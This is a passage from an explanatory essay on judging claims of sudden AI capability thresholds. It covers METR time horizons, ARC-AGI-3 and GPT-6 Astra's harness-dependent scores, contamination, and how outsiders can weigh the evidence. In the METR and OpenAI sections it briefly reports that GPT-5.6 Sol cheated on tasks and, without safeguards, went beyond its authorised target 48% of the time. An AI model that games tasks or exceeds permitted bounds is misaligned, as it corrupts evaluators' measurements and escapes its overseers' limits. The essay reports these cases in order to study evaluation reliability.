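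Within a few months, developers gave models more computing power to think with, used more reinforcement learning, and trained them to write out their reasoning. A new method is enough to explain a higher and steeper line, and none of this evidence points to a threshold in scale. Still, reinforcement learning may have begun to help at that time because base models had just become good enough to benefit from it, unlike the weaker models in Qu's experiments. An index of finished models can't settle this, because it includes no older base models that received the new training.

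### Time horizons at the end of the ruler

METR measures progress in hours instead of points. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of different lengths, fits a curve of success rate against length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The same curve also gives the 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

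On a chart in hours, a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals always seems to have just jumped, because the latest doubling accounts for half the chart's height. The doubling time is therefore more informative. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. This is a change in the growth rate, from about three and a half times a year to about 17 times. Other estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. METR based the new figures on a larger set of tasks but re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so a few models strongly influence the estimates.

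The recent values are much less certain because models now complete almost all the tasks in the test. METR's progress report (2026) for February called even the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated. When a model completes almost everything, its 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, so METR has to extrapolate, and a few results can change the estimate a lot.

In an extreme case, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even if the horizon doubles every 89 days.

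The scoring rule alone can determine whether progress appears to have slowed or jumped. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party guide that takes its figures from METR's data file. At one doubling every 89 days, the frontier should have reached about 29 hours by the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Under the scoring rule that gives Sol 11 hours, it would be well below the trend, and progress would have slowed to its old long-run rate. Under the rule that gives it 270 hours, Sol would be at more than nine times the trend value.

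GPT-5.6 Sol was particularly prone to cheating. When OpenAI tested how models respond to difficult or impossible tasks, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If Astra behaves as well in METR's tasks, its time horizon should depend less on how METR scores cheating, though the tasks would still be too short for it.

Gaps between measurements can also produce apparent jumps. METR warns on the page where it publishes the series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some models late or skip them. Metavert found on 6 October that METR had logged no update since 8 May. If the next point comes after a long gap, it should be compared with where the trend would have been by then, not with the previous point.

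The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps its own record of how models perform on cyberattack tasks over time. Results in 2026 were above its earlier trend. This could be the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump, but either way it concerns one field in which developers have made unusually fast progress. AISI's results are good evidence that progress in cyber ability has sped up, but the broader index shows no similar jump in other abilities.

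### What happens in real work

The technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that all of these series overstate what models can do outside tests. He used the ECI to estimate METR horizons for recent models, then compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes their staff's tasks. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. His estimate for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, implying horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes in real work.

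Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. He attributes much of the gap to the choice of tasks. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and ordinary work is messier.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without help, and these figures allow a rough check. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's. The other two rest on the assumptions that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length, and that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

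| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has hardly moved since March, which supports his conclusion that progress has been slow. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark. On these figures, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so Naam's conclusion depends a good deal on his choice of 80%. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour.

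An 80% standard is especially demanding in real work because some requests are impossible. Naam lists this objection himself. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Test designers try to remove impossible tasks, so this difference alone could make an agent's horizon much longer on a benchmark than in a workplace.

Some of the improvement could also come from researchers delegating different tasks, as OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems. If staff moved from an even split between the two to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, average success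 would rise from 52% to 68% with no change in the agents. If staff instead gave better agents harder problems, the success rate could understate the improvement.

Human help further complicates the comparison. An earlier instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), reported that more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with unclear outcomes.

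Naam compares how much models can do and how fast that is growing. Either could be lower than the benchmarks suggest whether or not there was a jump, so judging that requires looking at how results changed over time. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July across several lengths of task, and its October figures continue that rise. These figures show no month in which agents suddenly became able to do research.

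A jump could still come from AI that improves itself, with each generation building the next one faster. Naam estimated earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He presents this as his reading of the best current data, and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

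### Which gains people could have predicted

A threshold would be less worrying if developers could predict it. OpenAI made an early public attempt to predict capabilities with GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's success on part of the HumanEval programming test from models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute. It assumed the kind of curve that Hu and colleagues later fitted to their small models, but used compute instead of the number of parameters.

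The prediction was accurate, but OpenAI had restricted the method to problems that even its small models solved at least once in many attempts. This excluded the problems on which larger models might suddenly gain an ability that smaller ones lacked. The same report describes a task on which earlier models did worse as they got larger, a trend GPT-4 reversed, and says that some abilities remained hard to predict.

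Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They found that a few underlying dimensions of ability account for most of the differences in benchmark scores. Within a family of models, these abilities grow smoothly with compute, and families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Performance on several supposedly emergent tasks rose along an S-shaped curve as these abilities increased, and they could predict it from weaker models. They could also use simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

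*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) was less encouraging. It reviewed earlier results on how task performance changes as pretraining loss falls, and found a close fit to a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up, such as using different validation data, could completely alter the trend.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Ruan and colleagues predicted one kind of performance from other kinds, so they started with information about what a model can do. Lourie and colleagues looked at predictions from loss, which can fall without improving performance on a given task. The remaining 61% of cases are not all jumps, because some trends are noisy, some are flat and some run backwards. A developer can therefore fail to predict a score even when the model has not changed abruptly.

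The same goes for people who forecast AI as a whole. Someone who expected in September 2024 that the ECI would keep rising by 6 points a year would have been about 18 points too low by June 2026. Fewer than five of those points came from the jump that reasoning models brought. The rest built up steadily over 21 months because the new trend was steeper. The forecaster could have corrected most of the error by redrawing the trend line after the first few models.

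## Which checks can outsiders make on a claimed threshold?

Redrawing a trend line corrects a forecast but doesn't explain why progress sped up. Anyone judging a claimed threshold needs to know why, because at least six causes other than a threshold can produce the same steep rise in a score. The table lists each cause with an observation that would distinguish it.

| Explanation | Observation that sets it apart | Access needed |
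|---|---|---|
| Metric artefact | The jump shrinks when someone rescores the same outputs with a graded metric | Published outputs |
| Better elicitation or harness | An older model gains as much when it gets the same prompts, memory and tools | Use of both models |
| Test questions seen in training | The score falls on equally hard questions that the developer could not have seen | An evaluator's sealed questions |
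| Larger budget per task | The gain disappears when both models get the same budget | Use of both models, or published costs |
| Selective reporting | Results that the developer did not choose show a much smaller gain | An evaluator's full results |
| Steady progress | Models between the old and the new one lie on a smooth curve | Scores of several models, or checkpoints |
| Genuine threshold | With elicitation fixed, scores stay low across closely spaced checkpoints, then rise steeply near one value of a named quantity | Checkpoints from at least two training runs |

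Several rows can apply to the same result. A new model can be better than its predecessor, run in a better harness and have been trained on similar questions, so an observer has to estimate how much each factor contributed.

### What each level of access allows

Outsiders who have only public statements can check whether a claim specifies what drives the change and where it should occur. They can also check whether the two numbers in a comparison come from the same test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, many news outlets compared its score of 99.9% on one benchmark with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too.

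Outsiders can also compare archived versions of a web page. According to TNW, a Fortune reporter compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch post and found that the company had changed five metrics. Astra's reported rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A company can also make a model look better by choosing what to compare it with. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Google compared its new model with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that the new model always won.

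Anyone who can use the released model can test it on private questions. A small test is enough to detect a large gain. If the old model solves 20 of 50 tasks and the new one solves 35, the gain is 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. Measuring a rise from 30% to 36% with a margin no larger than the gain would take roughly 470 tasks. The tester should also rerun the old model with the new model's prompts, tools and spending limit, because differences in these could explain the gain.

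Independent evaluators can keep questions secret, use the same harness for every model and publish results that a developer might leave out. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a series of AI benchmarks, also publishes its testing code. It records models' reasoning, and its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses those records to study how the two models failed. AI laboratories donate to the foundation, which says the money does not influence its testing.

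Evaluators can also produce jumps in scores by changing a test. In October the ranking firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index with a large share of secret tasks. The scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent from one day to the next, although the models had not changed, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny.

Outsiders rarely get the training checkpoints they would need to tell a genuine threshold from fast but steady progress with much confidence. Without checkpoints, they can still rule out several of the other explanations, which makes a threshold more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

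### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

Astra is a good test case because OpenAI and an outside evaluator both published results on launch day, 3 September 2026. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can learn and reason as broadly as a person. The score most often cited with this claim was Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC Prize benchmark.

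ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the controls, the rules or the goal, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Under the rules in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each completed level is

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a small bonus for beating the human baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline and gives later levels more weight. Official scores come from 55 private games, and every model gets the same short prompt and no tools.

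| Model | Score in ARC Prize's own harness | Chance of passing each level, in a simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, by July | 1.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 30.2% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 62.7% | 88% |

In ARC Prize's tests, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by the model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but said the foundation was "not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop also said there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

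Comparisons with people on this benchmark can be misleading. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and Astra used fewer on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness. If anything, these details make Astra's result on the games more impressive, though they don't show that the games test intelligence more broadly.

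### How much the harness explains

The gap between 7.8% and 99.9% is about 92 points. Changing the model while keeping the standard harness accounts for 55, and changing Astra's harness accounts for the other 37.

OpenAI had already found in July that the harness could greatly affect a model's score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

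An older model also gains from better memory, but its 38.3% on the public games is still far below Astra's 99.9% on the private ones, which ARC Prize deliberately made harder. Elicitation therefore explains a good part of the headline score, but not the whole difference between the models.

The Provider Adapter harness relies on documented features that any OpenAI customer can use, so Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* overstates the problem when it describes the harness as proprietary and inaccessible to rivals. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings open to all customers but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons less equal, but considers this acceptable if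 evaluators report the settings and costs.

Harnesses built for particular games are a more serious problem. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game that it had failed completely without help, but on another game it scored zero with or without the harness. ARC Prize has released a harness that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves, so a perfect public score is no evidence of ability. TNW wrote that an Nvidia harness took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but the 30.2% came from private games, while *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists Nvidia's 100% as a self-reported score on public ones.

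Banwait's own system averaged about 60% on the public games in a single pass but scored 16.53 on the hidden games in the official competition, where it had nine hours, one graphics processor and no network access. The formulas for the two scores differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Banwait also found that input format can matter a great deal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the first level of one game after 200–300 actions when it received the grid as rows of numbers. It passed in 12–24 actions when given a picture of the same grid, and in six when given a picture, a description and the ability to run code. This was a single trial on an easy level, and ARC Prize disagrees that perception holds models back. If he is right, part of any gain in the standard harness could come from better grid reading instead of better planning.

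### Money, practice and selection

A larger budget does not explain the difference between Astra's two scores. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. In the standard harness, Astra's highest reasoning setting was also the cheapest, probably because a model that has figured out a game needs fewer moves. Comparing Astra with Sol is harder because Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token. A test that gave both models the same budget per game would settle whether spending explains any difference between their scores.

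Even the cheaper run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt, plus bonuses. Astra may have matched people on number of actions, but at that price it would not yet replace them at this task.

It is harder to establish whether Astra had been trained on similar games. The test games are private, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them, though ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of leaks because it has to send them to developers' servers during testing. Training on imitations is a greater concern. ARC Prize believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on large numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly used the benchmark's numerical code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

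Researchers raised the same question about Opus 5 in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with familiar mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning said this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on that type of puzzle.

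Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that a single weak result could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. The exchange shows how an outsider can estimate how far a gain extends, though it does not settle what Anthropic trained on. Astra needs the same test, ideally on several kinds of game that developers had no reason to train on.

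Selective reporting explains little of Astra's score, because ARC Prize published results for all six reasoning settings in both harnesses. The 99.9% is the best of six runs in the Provider Adapter harness, but the other five scored between 96.7% and 98.6%, and the average of all six is only 1.6 points below the best.

Selection matters much more for the claim about an AGI era. Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and long documents, but made far fewer false statements on a test of knowledge. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought the changing figures were more ordinary, because scores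 often move in the last hours before a launch.

Later results also suggest that Astra is a strong model but not far ahead of its competitors. On the Vals Index, which weights tasks by the size of the industries they come from, Astra scored 63.13%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.90% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.97%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*. A model with a large lead on one benchmark and none on broader ones has made a specific advance. Calling that advance the start of an AGI era requires evidence of broad gains, which these results don't provide.

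### Steady progress or a threshold

The scoring rules could make steady progress on ARC-AGI-3 look sudden. A model has to pass each level to reach the next, so early failures cost it the most valuable levels. Suppose every game has five levels, with weights rising from 1 to 5, and a model passes each level it reaches with probability q, using as many actions as a person. Its expected score is

(q + 2q² + 3q³ + 4q⁴ + 5q⁵) / 15

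The last column of the earlier table gives the value of q that would produce each score. Between Opus 5 and Astra, the score rose by 32.5 points, the largest step in the table, but q rose by only 18 points. The odds of passing a level roughly tripled or quadrupled with each successive model. This calculation is only an illustration, because real levels differ in difficulty and a model that understands a game will tend to pass several. But it shows that the official scores are compatible with fairly regular improvement.

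The rules have also changed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in March, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, but 0.50% in the foundation's April paper. Between the two reports, ARC Prize loosened its human baseline from the second-best tester to roughly the median. That can't be the only difference, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. Changes this small hardly affect the later gains, but they could mislead someone who measures progress as a multiple of the first score.

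Some evidence suggests that the rise was predictable. When Sol scored 7.8% in July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. Astra's result is consistent with that rough forecast. The scores between Sol's and Astra's, including about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models and 30.2% for Opus 5, also fit a fast climb better than a single jump from near zero.

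ARC Prize noticed that frontier models now tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to complete it about as efficiently as people. Performance on each game may therefore jump at its own threshold while the average over many games rises smoothly. ARC Prize uses the phrase "step-function change" to describe a difference between released models, without identifying a quantity that crossed a particular value.

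Astra's gain in the standard harness could therefore reflect steady progress, possibly with practice on similar games. It could also reflect a real threshold, though nothing in the public results favours that explanation over steady progress. To decide between them, OpenAI would need to give checkpoints of Astra identical post-training, test them on sealed games, and plot the results against loss or compute. It would also need to repeat this in another training run, because a different random seed can move an apparent threshold.

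### Updating on evidence without counting it twice

An observer can combine checks like these by keeping track of odds. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

As an invented example, suppose an observer gives a claimed threshold a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. A test then produces a result that is four times more likely if the threshold is real than if it isn't, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. Further evidence that is twice as likely if the threshold is real raises the odds to 8 to 9, or 47%.

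Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 900 false. If the first result occurs for 40% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, 40 true and 90 false claims remain. If the second occurs for 60% of the remaining true claims and 30% of the remaining false ones, 24 true and 27 false claims remain. The two favourable results raise the probability that the claim is true from 10% to about 47%, so it is still slightly more likely to be false.

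The second step is valid only if the observer takes the first result into account when estimating how likely the second is. Astra's scores in the two harnesses come from the same model and the same games, so practice on similar games would raise both. Kamradt's remark about a "meaningful step change", which OpenAI quoted in its launch announcement, also rests on those tests. An observer who has read ARC Prize's post learns little more from the remark or from news reports that repeat it.

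Treating related evidence as independent can make readers far too confident. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a claim is true, then sees five articles reporting the same test result. If the reader counts each article as new evidence that multiplies the odds by four, the odds rise to 1,024 to 9, a probability of about 99%. Counting the result only once gives odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%.

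The overlap is often only partial. After a good score on one puzzle benchmark, an observer might put the chance of a good score on a similar one at 90% if there is a threshold and 75% if there isn't. The second good score is then only 1.2 times as likely with a threshold as without one, so it raises the probability of a threshold from 31% to 35%. A sealed test in an unrelated field, run by someone else, would usually add more evidence because fewer of the same mistakes could affect it.

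Unfavourable results should also change the observer's estimate. If a flat score on a broad index is half as likely with a threshold in general ability as without one, seeing that score lowers the observer's probability of a threshold from 47% back to 31%. The impression that AI has reached a critical moment should not change the estimate at all. The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that exponential growth gives this impression at every point on the curve, with or without a threshold.

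### A laboratory with no public model

When a laboratory has released nothing, as with SSI, outsiders have none of the kind of results that helped them judge Astra. They have to rely on what people say and do. How useful that evidence is depends on who benefits from the claim and whether the claim could be shown to be false.

Investors may have seen the model, so their testimony could be informative. But they also own shares that become more valuable if other people believe them. In the same Live Science article, the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft accuses AI executives of talking "nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Someone with a motive to exaggerate might make the same claim whether or not it is true, so hearing it should barely change the odds that it is.

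A prediction deserves more attention if it can be proved wrong. Baker's remark about an August launch could be checked and turned out to be wrong, which is a reason to give his next prediction less weight. Casado's praise for an unnamed company's model is much harder to refute.

Funding shows that investors see a chance of a very large return, but they may still think success is unlikely. Suppose an investor believes a company valued at $32 billion has a 5% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is $50 billion, so the investor may buy shares even though the company will probably fail. Adjusting for time and risk would reduce that figure, but the same reasoning applies. Outsiders learn more from an investment if the investor has tested the model and publishes the results.

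Hiring provides somewhat better evidence when experienced researchers leave well-paid jobs to join the laboratory. They risk part of their careers and can often judge the field. But most must decide before they see the laboratory's most secret results, and once they join they may hold shares too. If people who had seen those results kept leaving, that would be a bad sign, although people also leave for personal reasons.

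A genuine demonstration can still be weak evidence of capability. Suppose a model solves only 5% of tasks. If the laboratory tries 100 tasks, it has about a 56% chance of getting at least five successes to show investors. If an outsider chooses five tasks in advance, the chance that the model solves all of them is about one in 3.2 million. The two demonstrations could look identical, so an observer has to know who chose the tasks and how many attempts the laboratory discarded.

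Silence is weak evidence against a breakthrough, because a laboratory may be protecting a discovery or may have nothing to show. If, hypothetically, 70% of laboratories with a breakthrough and 90% of those without one would stay silent for a given period, silence would lower the probability of a breakthrough from 10% to about 8%. Silence is stronger evidence if the laboratory has missed its own deadline or urgently needs money that a result would bring in.

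### Evidence a laboratory could publish without a product

Keeping a model private doesn't require keeping all evidence private. Such a laboratory could publish:

- Dated predictions that name the tasks, the expected scores and the results that would count as failure. To keep the details secret for a while, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document, and release the document later. Anyone could then check that the text had not changed.
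- Results on sealed tests, with the number of attempts, tools, running time and cost. The evaluator would choose the questions, and both sides would agree beforehand to publish whatever the outcome.
- A report by outside evaluators who can choose their own tests and publish unfavourable results. It should disclose who paid for the work and what the laboratory prevented them from testing.
- Loss at successive checkpoints, with scores on the same tasks at each one.

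Each method leaves room for abuse. A laboratory that made 20 secret predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, would have an 88% chance of at least one success and could reveal only a successful one. It should therefore announce how many predictions it has made and eventually reveal them all. Sealed tests can leak if the laboratory keeps records of the questions. The ARC Prize competition reduces this risk by running systems offline on hidden games. An evaluator could supervise a similar test of a large model on isolated machines, though the model would need more than one graphics processor.

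Cost is a weak reason to refuse, since ARC Prize's official runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each and the company has raised billions. Secrecy is a better reason, because figures for compute or training data could help competitors. But a laboratory could plot task scores against loss without revealing the model's size, its design or the compute behind each point.

Outsiders could best check a claimed threshold if the laboratory published a prediction along with later checkpoints. Before finishing a training run, the laboratory could predict that checkpoints with a loss above a stated value will solve fewer than 5% of an evaluator's tasks, while those just below it will solve more than half. The evaluator would test the checkpoints in random order without knowing their losses. If scores rose gradually across the checkpoints, the threshold claim would have failed, though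 the model might still be excellent.
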